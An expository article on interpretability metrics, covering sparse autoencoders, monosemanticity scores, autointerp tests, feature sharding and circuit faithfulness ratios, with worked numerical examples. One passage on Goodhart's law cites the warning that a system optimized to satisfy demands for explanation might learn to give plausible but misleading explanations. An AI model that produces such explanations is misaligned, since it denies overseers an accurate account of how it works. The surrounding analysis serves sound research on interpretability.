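# Whether interpretability is one measurable quantity, and what happens when its measures are optimized

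## What interpretability scores measure, and why it matters whether they agree

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Much of the recent work is mechanistic, meaning that researchers try to identify what the internal parts of a neural network do. They use scores to judge whether one network, or one way of dividing a network into parts, is more interpretable than another. Some scores measure whether each part represents a single thing. Others measure how short the explanation is, whether it matches what the network computes, or whether it helps people predict what the network will do.

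Anyone who acts on a score needs to know which of these it measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives the hypothetical example of a safety team that examines the parts of a model whose descriptions sound malicious, finds none that cause deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. Parts with harmless-sounding descriptions could still be causing the deception, and a high score for the quality of the descriptions would not rule this out.

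### Neurons, concepts and superposition

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is clearly positive. A layer of n neurons produces n activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space.

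Some neurons fire for one recognizable concept, and if all of them did, reading a network would mostly mean labelling its neurons. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five input features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features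 in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which shows why it helps for features to be rare. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on/off features, which are read back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This works unless both features are present, in which case h is zero and both look absent. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs at p = 0.01. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

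However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are stored at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Under either account, single neurons are poor units to interpret, and researchers have looked for better ones.

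### Sparse autoencoders, circuits and ablation

The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Its encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry by a direction of its own and adds up the results to give a reconstruction ĥ. Each entry with its direction is a latent, and all the latents together form the dictionary. ("Unit" covers both neurons and latents.) In the standard version, training minimizes the following loss, averaged over the activations that a large body of text produces:

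‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the latents' activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. The researcher wants a low L0, which is the average number of latents active on one input. But L0 stays the same when an activation shrinks a little, so a training procedure that works by small adjustments can't minimize it directly. The second term therefore uses the sum of sizes, which does change. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each input.

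A dictionary describes what one layer represents. To describe how a model's parts work together, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of those parts and their connections said to perform a given task. One well-known circuit completes repeated sequences, so it predicts C after the text A B C A B. In a small two-layer model, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) marks each token with the token before it. A second head uses these marks to find what followed B the first time.

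Researchers test such claims by ablation, which means replacing a part's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input to see what depends on that part. A circuit is necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

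### Four properties

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. The most common measure of monosemanticity is the autointerp score. A language model writes a description of a unit from examples of text where the unit fires, and the score is how well a language model can use that description alone to predict where the unit fires in other text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that this score doesn't measure monosemanticity, because a unit that encodes five unrelated concepts can score as high as a unit that encodes one if the description lists all five.

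Compactness is how few parts, connections or bits an explanation needs. Measures of it include L0 and the number of connections in a circuit. These are easy to compute, but deciding what to count is difficult.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation the model performs. Researchers usually test it by ablation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight ways of scoring it and argues that they share a concept that is not fully specified, so each score fills in choices the concept leaves open. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on earlier work by Miller and colleagues, who found that ablation-based scores are highly sensitive to changes in method that seem insignificant. Such a score therefore depends on the researcher's procedure as well as on the circuit.

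Simulatability is how well a person or another model can predict the model's behaviour from the explanation. Barez and colleagues measure it as the rate of correct predictions with the explanation minus the rate without it, which removes what people could have guessed anyway. Protocols also vary for this measure. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, whereas earlier work measured how far people's numerical estimates were from the true output.

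The division into four is for convenience. Barez and colleagues use five dimensions, including stability, which is whether a finding holds up when the random seed changes or the input is paraphrased. They consider no single dimension sufficient.

### Lipton's argument

The dispute over whether such properties belong under one name goes back to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Researchers at the time routinely called a model interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined. His reading of the literature pointed to the second, and he wrote that interpretability was "not a monolithic concept".

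Lipton distinguished three ways a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. (This is stricter than the sense above, which requires only correct predictions.) It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it settles on a unique solution. Lipton treated post-hoc explanations as a separate category. These are produced after the fact, as a written justification might be, and may be useful without revealing how the model works.

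A model can be more interpretable by one of these notions and less interpretable by another. On algorithmic transparency, Lipton agrees with the common view that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are more interpretable than deep networks. But to match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs that no longer mean much individually, while the network can use nearly raw inputs that are still meaningful. A deep enough decision tree can likewise be harder to step through than a compact neural network. Lipton advised defining interpretability before making any claim about it.

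*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used taxonomy, arranged Lipton's three categories as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This nesting would allow models to be graded on a single scale, but it fits badly with Lipton's definitions. A person can step through a five-node decision tree even if nobody can prove anything about the search that found it. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) still sort sixteen methods by Lipton's categories. They use what they call structural proxies, such as sparsity in linear models and the size of trees, and decline to compare interpretability across different classes of model because they see no consistent and objective way to do it.

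### One function, two explanations

Computing the parity of ten bits shows how a method can have some of the four properties without the others. The parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. One way to compute it is with a table that has a row for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, where each row fires only on its own input and gives the answer for it. Another is with a chain of XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The first gate compares bits one and two, the second compares that result with bit three, and so on until the ninth gate outputs the answer.

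| | Table | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1,024 | 9 |
| Inputs on which one unit fires | 1 | 512 |
| Units active on an average input | 1 | 4.5 |
| Outputs predicted correctly | all | all |

The table scores higher on monosemanticity because each of its units fires on only one input, which is as specific as a unit can be. The chain is more compact when measured by number of parts, since the table has more than a hundred times as many. But the table is more compact when measured by L0, which counts active units per input. So even for a single property, the ranking can depend on what is counted.

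The table's lead on monosemanticity also depends on which concepts are allowed. Each gate in the chain computes the parity of the bits so far. If only particular bit patterns count as concepts, the first gate stands for two of them (01 and 10) and the ninth for 512, which makes it highly polysemantic. If "an odd number of ones so far" is allowed as a concept, every gate stands for exactly one thing. Elhage and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to define a feature. They considered arbitrary functions of the input, then properties that humans can understand, and finally used properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular.

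*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) claims more confidently that, given a fixed set of premises, a model's interpretability is a formal property that is fully and objectively determined. This is true for parity. Once the list of concepts is fixed, anyone can count how many each gate stands for. But the result depends on the list, and the formal treatment does not specify which list to use.

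Both explanations predict every output, but at most one is faithful to how a given network computes it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that one can build an equivalent neural network for any circuit of logic gates, so either explanation could be the faithful one. Ablation would distinguish the two constructions. Silencing one row of the table changes the output on at most one input, whereas holding one gate of the chain at zero gives the wrong answer on 512 inputs.

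A trained network can have several incompatible explanations that all score perfectly on the standard tests, even when the network is small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits, the smallest case of parity, and enumerated the candidate explanations. Many different circuits reproduced the network's outputs with zero error, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed. The team also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values between inputs and checking whether the network responded as it would if it were running each algorithm. Both passed perfectly.

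### Two questions about the scores

Scores that disagree on an invented example may still agree on real networks, just as height and weight are different properties that tend to rise together. The first question is whether the scores track one property in practice. Some evidence suggests they do not. In one comparison in *DUNE* (2026), three dictionaries ranked in opposite orders by autointerp score and by reconstruction quality. To answer the question, researchers also need to score random baselines, which are deliberately meaningless models or dictionaries, to see how high a score is possible without any understanding.

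The second question is what happens when a score becomes a training target. All these scores are to some degree proxies for a property that nobody can measure directly. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people or training procedures optimize it. Lipton gives a lending example in which borrowers can improve their credit rating by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which does nothing for their ability to repay. Lipton also warns that an algorithm optimized to satisfy people's subjective demands for explanation might learn to give plausible but misleading explanations.

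When the score measures simplicity, the failure is often disguised complexity, which optimization has moved to a place the score does not count. The SAE loss above, for example, penalizes the latents' activations but not the lengths of the decoder's directions. Dividing every activation by 100 and making every direction 100 times longer cuts the penalty to a hundredth without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Barez and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to hold every direction at length one.

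## Scoring whether a unit stands for one thing

Monosemanticity scores measure how much the inputs that make a unit fire have in common. Different scores base this on human labels for the inputs, a second network's measure of how alike two images are, the other units that fire at the same time, or a language model's attempt to describe the pattern in words. Although these scores are meant to detect when a unit stands for more than one concept, several of them can miss a second concept.

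### Scores that need labelled data

The class selectivity index requires inputs that people have sorted into classes, such as photographs labelled by the object they show. For each class, the researcher averages the unit's activation over the inputs in it. With μ_max as the highest of these averages and μ_rest as the mean of all the others, the index is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

If activations are never negative, this index runs from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. Because it averages over all the other classes, a unit can score near 1 even if it responds strongly to several. For example, if a data set has 1,000 classes and a unit has an average activation of 1 on five unrelated classes and 0 on the other 995, μ_rest is 4/999, or about 0.004, and the index is 0.992.

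Sparse probing starts from a concept and looks for units that carry it. The researcher collects examples with and without the concept and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart using only one unit or a handful. With one unit, the classifier is a threshold on the activation, and the score is its accuracy on new examples. High accuracy shows that the unit carries the concept, but the test may miss other things the unit carries if the examples without the concept don't include them. For example, a unit that fires on both French text and recipes will perfectly separate French news from English news, because neither set contains recipes.

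Single-unit accuracy also leaves out how far the concept is spread over other units. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, propose a feature monosemanticity score (FMS) that takes this into account. They train decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes/no questions about single latents. The question at the root of the tree picks out the most informative latent. Write A₀ for the accuracy of that latent alone, A₁ for the accuracy of the best latent that remains after the researcher removes it, and G for the average gain over A₀ as deeper trees draw on more latents. For one concept, the score is

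FMS = A₀ × [2(A₀ − A₁) + (1 − G)] / 2

The factor of 2 is there because guessing is right half the time when the examples are balanced, so A₀ − A₁ can't exceed 0.5. In the ideal case one latent classifies perfectly, the others do no better than guessing, and the score is 1. For an existing SAE trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, Härle and colleagues found that the best latent was 75% accurate. Removing it cost only 5 points, and deeper trees gained 21 points on average. That gives 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) / 2, or 0.33. (The paper prints 0.34, presumably from unrounded inputs.)

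Much of this score depends on how many units detect a concept, although monosemanticity is about how many concepts a single unit detects. If a dictionary contains two identical latents that both detect a concept perfectly, each is as monosemantic as possible, but the score drops to 0.5 because removing one of them doesn't reduce accuracy. The score also stays above zero when no latent carries any information about the concept. In that case A₀ and A₁ are both 0.5 and deeper trees are no more accurate, which yields 0.25. The Llama result is therefore not far above what a dictionary with no information about the concept would get. The three ingredients are more informative separately than combined.

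### Scores that compare the activating images

Labels limit researchers to concepts that somebody thought of in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) avoids labels by using an image encoder, a separate network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images get embeddings that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the images are (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). A unit's MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly.

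The weights come from normalized activations. If a unit has activation aₙ on image n, then

ãₙ = (aₙ − min) / (max − min)

where the minimum and maximum are over all the images. The weight of a pair is ãₙ × ãₘ. The score is the sum of weight times similarity over all pairs, divided by the sum of the weights.

Suppose a unit has activations of 6 and 5 on two photographs of parrots, 3 on a photograph of a ruler and 1 on a photograph of a street. The minimum is 1 and the range is 5, so the normalized activations are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Suppose also that the encoder gives the two parrot photographs a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler photograph.

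| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1 and parrot 2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| Parrot 1 and ruler | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.040 |
| Parrot 2 and ruler | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| Any image and street | 0 | any | 0 |
| Total | 1.52 | | 0.792 |

The score is 0.792 / 1.52, or 0.52. If the unit responded to the ruler as weakly as to the street, only the parrots would count and the score would be 0.9. The published paper is a better source for the formula than Pach and colleagues' preprint, where an early version divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That version would give 0.13 here and would push the scores of all rarely active units towards zero.

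Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by showing people the 16 images that most strongly activate each of two units and asking which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. They asked 1,000 such questions, with three answers to each, and the majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. But the researchers deliberately included many pairs with large differences. Latents in one of their typical dictionaries have a mean score of 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so two latents picked at random usually have much closer scores, and people would agree with the score less often. People also saw only the images with the strongest activations, and a unit's weaker activations can include a second concept.

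The score depends heavily on the encoder. In Pach and colleagues' preprint, the original neurons of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, average 0.01 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) traces such differences to how tightly an encoder's embeddings cluster around a common direction. Two images picked at random have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 in DINOv3, so a score of 0.5 could be excellent or meaningless, depending on the encoder.

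The normalization probably also distorts comparisons between SAE latents and ordinary neurons. Neurons in these layers take both negative and positive values, and the formula maps the most negative value to 0. A typical image then gets a middling weight, so nearly every pair of images contributes to the score, which comes out close to the average similarity of any two images. This would explain why the neurons of a layer all score almost the same, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003 under DINOv2. Their low scores may come as much from dense activations as from mixed concepts.

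At the opposite extreme, a latent that fires on only two images has a score equal to the similarity between them. In the widest dictionaries, the best latent in every layer scores 1.00, and some of these may score that high simply because they fire on a few near-duplicates.

Filus and Pokuciński's own proposal, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, needs neither labels nor an encoder. It describes each image by the set of latents active on it, counting a latent as active if it exceeds its average activation in the training data. The similarity of two images is then

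shared latents / (shared latents + latents active on only one of the two)

A latent's score is the average of this similarity over pairs of images that activate it, in practice up to 1,000 random pairs. If one image activates latents for wings, beak and feathers, and another activates latents for wings, beak and sky, they share two of the four latents, so their similarity is 0.5. The idea is that a latent for bird wings will tend to fire with those for beaks and feathers, while the latents that fire with a polysemantic latent will vary from image to image.

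That assumption fails for concepts that occur in many settings. A latent for the colour red would get a low score because it fires on cars, fruit and sunsets. A latent that mixes two concepts would get a high score if they always appear together. Filus and Pokuciński recommend also measuring how much the model's own representations vary across the images that activate a latent, to check for latents that fire together without sharing any content.

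The score also has a minimum that depends on sparsity, which gives SAEs with fewer active latents an advantage. Two images that activate a latent share at least that latent, so if each has 10 active latents, their similarity can't fall below 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active latents each, the minimum is 1/127, which is less than 0.01.

Filus and Pokuciński tested whether the score predicts anything useful by training classifiers on SAE activations and then setting the latents most relevant to a class to zero. Accuracy on that class fell further in SAEs with higher average scores. Across 18 SAEs trained on CLIP, with four latents removed, the drop in accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with the Tversky score and 0.65 with the MonoSemanticity score. For DINOv3, where the encoder distorts less, the two correlations were about equal (0.88 and 0.89). But the SAEs also differed in how many latents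 they allowed to be active. Those with fewer active latents tended to have both higher Tversky scores and larger drops in accuracy, so the correlation may be due more to sparsity than to monosemanticity.

### Scores based on descriptions

Text is harder to compare in this way, because what a word means depends on its context. For language models, researchers therefore mostly rely on autointerp scores. There are several ways to test a description:

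- In simulation, a language model reads the description and predicts the unit's activation on every token of a new text, usually from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation with the true activations.
- In detection, the model only has to judge whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marks are where the unit fires.

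According to Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, detection and fuzzing cut the cost of scoring 1.5 million latents from about $200,000 to about $1,300. Detection and fuzzing scores correlate only moderately with simulation scores (0.61).

All these variants need unlabelled text and a capable language model, and all are open to the objection that a description can simply list unrelated concepts. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles, which the description "Socrates or Los Angeles" predicts perfectly. The score measures how much better a model predicts the latent with the description than without it, and doesn't count the concepts in the description. A latent that encodes a single concept can also get a low score if the concept is hard to put into words. So autointerp measures whether the pattern can be stated, regardless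 of how many concepts the unit holds.

Unrelated triggers sometimes lower a latent's score, because the explaining model is given only a few examples and its description may cover just one of the triggers. Whether the score falls depends on the test examples. If the Socrates latent fires on 0.01% of tokens and the researcher samples test passages at random, the sample will probably contain neither trigger. A model that always predicts "does not fire" will then be right every time, even with a description that omits Los Angeles. Similarly, if a latent fires on nearly everything, a model that always predicts "fires" will almost always be right. Predicting activations on a scale has a separate problem, because one extreme value can push all the others into the lowest few steps.

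### A ranking test for dominant latents

Zhang and Wang designed a test called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation) to fix the sampling problem. A language model reads the 20 passages on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a description of at most 15 words. It then receives the description and three other passages, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the latent's activation range, and has to rank the passages by how strongly the latent fires on them. The score is the percentage of rankings that are entirely correct. Random guessing would get one ranking in six right.

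Because every question contains strong and weak examples, a model can't do well by always giving the same answer. To test whether ranking helps, the researchers compared the correct description of each of 80 synthetic latents with a false one that swapped the strong and medium triggers. The ranking test gave the correct description the higher score in all 80 cases. Predicting activations on a scale did so in 67, and yes/no methods did so in at most 22.

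DAME also changes how latents are chosen for scoring. The usual practice is to average a score over a dictionary as if all latents were equally important, but a few fire far more often than others. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation. If three latents are active at 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of the activation, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. DAME averages each latent's dominance over many inputs, divides the latents into four equal groups from most to least dominant, and samples 20 from each.

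The researchers applied this to more than 600 SAEs, mostly trained on language models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% correct rankings, against 64.1% for the rest. In 65.2% of the SAEs, the dominant quarter did worse. The gap varied with the design of the SAE:

| SAE design | Most dominant quarter (%) | Difference from the rest (points) | Significant? |
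|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | −5.9 | yes |
| TopK | 59.2 | −5.1 | yes |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | −4.0 | yes |
| P-anneal | 67.1 | −3.2 | borderline (p = 0.05) |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5 | −1.1 | yes |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | +1.1 | no |
| Gated | 60.8 | +1.7 | no |

TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, and BatchTopK keeps a fixed number on average over a batch. The Matryoshka SAEs use the BatchTopK rule on a nested dictionary. The remaining designs control sparsity through the training loss.

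Zhang and Wang suspect that their settings caused the two exceptions. The default values they used left far more latents active in these designs (a median of 691 per input for one set of JumpReLU SAEs), which spreads the activation out. An experiment with synthetic data supports this explanation for JumpReLU. They generated activations from 128 known concepts and trained 15 SAEs of each design at controlled sparsity. All 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed a significant deficit among dominant latents, but only 3 of the 15 Gated SAEs did, so the Gated design may really be less prone to the problem.

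The synthetic data also matter because DAME is an autointerp score, so the objection about lists of concepts applies to it too. The 15-word limit helps somewhat, since five unrelated triggers barely fit, but a lower ranking score for dominant latents could still mean only that they are harder to describe. In the synthetic data the concepts are known, so latents can be tested without descriptions. Zhang and Wang measured how much more strongly each latent correlates with its best-matching concept than with the runner-up, and this margin was significantly smaller for dominant latents in 71 of 105 SAEs. This is better evidence about monosemanticity than the main result, although it comes from artificial activations.

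The researchers tested other explanations for the deficit in three ways. Dominant latents tend to fire often, which alone might make them harder to describe, so the researchers compared latents with similar firing frequencies. They also allowed longer descriptions on 28 SAEs, and tried every combination of two explaining models and two judging models on six SAEs. The average deficit persisted in all three checks. It also appeared in public SAEs for larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

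The deficit is therefore probably real but small on average. A difference of 2.3 points would rarely change anyone's opinion of a particular latent, and about a third of the SAEs don't show a deficit, though it is large enough to matter for TopK and BatchTopK. Dominance also measures only a share of the SAE's activation. A latent with a large activation can have little effect on the output if later layers don't use it, so dominant latents don't necessarily contribute most to the model's computation, although Zhang and Wang describe them that way.

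### Latents that share a direction

None of the scores so far accounts for a unit's effect on the rest of the model. An SAE's encoder determines when a latent fires, and its decoder holds the direction the latent adds, so two latents can fire on quite different inputs and add nearly the same direction. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. In their example, an SAE could have one latent for colour, or several that each fire for colour in a particular context, such as a certain grammatical role. Only one of the several would fire on any one input, so the reconstruction and the L0 would look just as good.

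They found a real case in an SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on the language model Pythia-160M. One latent fires on the definite article, "the". Another fires on possessive determiners, such as "whose" and the possessive 's. In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Their encoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.21, while their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74.

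To test whether the two directions have similar effects on the model, the researchers added each one, at equal strength, to the model's activations in places where neither latent was active. Both additions raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61 on average). The two effects on the model's outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

Each of these latents would do well on a test of monosemanticity, because each fires in one kind of context that is easy to describe. But someone who looked only at the "the" latent to see how much the model relied on the shared direction would miss every case in which the other latent supplied it. Switching off one latent would also leave the other in place.

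It is hard to say how common this is. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant when the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a dominant latent has 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fire in largely separate places, which is what sharding requires. In another 15.3%, one latent fires almost only where the other does. These figures come from comparing directions and firing patterns. Zhang and Wang report testing effects on the model's output only for the determiner pair, so the pairs in these percentages are better read as candidates.

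### Which score to use

For vision, the MonoSemanticity score is a reasonable default, since it needs no labels and has at least been compared with human judgements. Researchers should report the encoder and the average similarity of random image pairs under it, and should prefer an encoder with a low average. The Tversky score is a useful second measure when only a strongly clustered encoder such as CLIP is available, provided the SAEs have similar numbers of active latents. Neither score is good for comparing latents with ordinary neurons.

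For language, a ranking test such as DAME is preferable to yes/no detection on random text. Short descriptions make it harder to hide several concepts in a list, and checking a sample of them for the word "or" can help find those that still do. Results for dominant latents are best reported in a separate row, next to the similarity of their decoder directions. A researcher who wants a test that doesn't rely on descriptions can use words with several meanings, as Gouki, Furuta and colleagues (2025) do in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. For example, a latent for the financial sense of "bank" should not activate on mentions of river banks.

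With labelled data, single-unit accuracy is a good first measure, but the examples without the concept should include other things the unit might respond to. Listing the unit's average activation on every labelled class also helps, because it would reveal a case like the five-concept unit that scored 0.992 on class selectivity. The FMS is more suitable when the aim is to change a model's behaviour through a single latent, because then it matters whether other latents carry the same concept.

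In every case the result depends on how finely the researcher divides concepts. For example, a unit might fire equally for 100 breeds of dog and for nothing else. If the data set has 1,000 classes, including one for each breed, the unit's class selectivity index is 0.82, well below that of the unit with five unrelated concepts. If the data set has a single class for dogs, the index is 1. Härle and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their score, and chose decision trees partly because the levels of a tree can reflect different levels of abstraction.

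Scores computed without labels favour concepts at a particular level of generality. In a preprint, Pach and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE, whose latents are arranged in nested groups, on photographs of plants and animals. The smallest group has to reconstruct the activations by itself, which favours broad concepts, and later groups can add detail. The average MonoSemanticity score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. Images of a single family of species look more alike than images of a whole kingdom, so a latent for a broad category will score lower even if it represents that category perfectly.

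*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* defines monosemanticity relative to a chosen level of detail. A unit is monosemantic if it corresponds to a single variable that plays a causal role in the model's computation, and if splitting it further would not improve the explanation at that level. A unit for dogs could therefore be monosemantic when explaining how a model distinguishes animals from vehicles, but too coarse when explaining how it distinguishes beagles from poodles. The paper treats other criteria either as inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or as properties that make a unit easier for people to understand.

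## Measuring the size of an explanation and its match to the model

Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if it is easy to describe in words. To explain a behaviour, researchers therefore have to show which parts of the model produce it. They usually present those parts as a circuit and report its size and how faithful it is to the model.

A circuit's size means little without a measure of its faithfulness to the model, and vice versa, because the whole network is perfectly faithful and an empty circuit is the smallest possible. The claim that a task needs only 200 connections is informative only alongside a figure for how much of the model's behaviour those connections reproduce and the test used to measure it.

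### What to count

Researchers represent a network as a graph. The nodes are components, typically attention heads and MLPs (the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers), and the edges connect one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that many circuit studies use, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, or 156 components in all. It has far more edges, because each component can read the output of every earlier one. *Explanation Multiplicity* counts 32,491 edges, treating each head's three inputs separately. In that count, a head in the first of the model's 12 blocks has 409 outgoing edges and a head in the last block has 2. Ten heads could therefore have 4,090 outgoing edges or only 20, depending on which blocks they are in.

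*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), puts different kinds of circuit on one scale by converting everything to edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges. Each of the 768 numbers in a component's output in GPT-2 small counts as 1/768 of that component's edges, or about half an edge for a head in the first block. Methods that select nodes do poorly in the benchmark, and Mueller and colleagues think this is because each node adds so many edges to the circuit.

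The size of a circuit made of SAE latents can be counted per input or in total. Suppose 20 latents matter on each of 100 prompts, and 5 of them are the same every time while the other 15 never recur. The explanation for any one prompt has 20 latents, but the whole circuit has 1,505. Neither figure includes the SAE's dictionary, although nobody can use the explanation without it. A count of bits, or of the steps in a proof about the model, might include it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be sparse in ordinary neurons too, which would make the dictionary unnecessary.

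Some studies also include parts of the model in an explanation automatically. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) looks for circuits of latents that handle temporarily ambiguous sentences. When it tests these circuits in the small model Pythia-70m, it includes the word embeddings and all first-layer latents, whether or not they passed the threshold for inclusion.

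### The faithfulness ratio

The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how well the model still performs the task. Researchers compare this with the full model and with a model in which they have ablated everything:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a task with two possible answers, its circuit is right 86% of the time, and the fully ablated model is right 50% of the time by guessing. Faithfulness is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90. Subtracting 0.50 removes credit for guessing. Some studies use the simpler ratio 0.86 / 0.90, which gives about 0.96.

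For language models, performance is usually measured as a logit difference, which is the score (logit) the model gives to the right next token minus the score it gives to a particular wrong one. This difference has no upper limit, so the faithfulness ratio can go well above 1. For one type of ambiguous sentence, the Pythia-70m circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms* has a faithfulness of 3.48. This can happen when the circuit leaves out parts of the full model that work against the right answer. Such a circuit is a worse explanation of the model because it performs the task better than the model does. Another circuit, in a Gemma model, had a faithfulness of only 0.07. Adding more latents moved the ratio towards 1, but slowly and with reversals.

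The result also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after taking the ratio. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives a ratio of 2 / 2.25, or 0.89. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives 0.75 and 2, which average to 1.38. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a substantial gap between the two methods for a well-known circuit. On a few prompts the ratio was in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

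### Sufficiency, completeness and errors

A ratio near 1 shows that the circuit is sufficient under the ablation used. It doesn't show that the circuit is complete, meaning that it includes everything the model uses for the task. If two heads both copy the right name to the output and either would be enough, a circuit with just one of them passes the test. The researcher can detect the missing head only by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. Even this reverse test can mislead, because a part that is normally idle may take over once the circuit is ablated.

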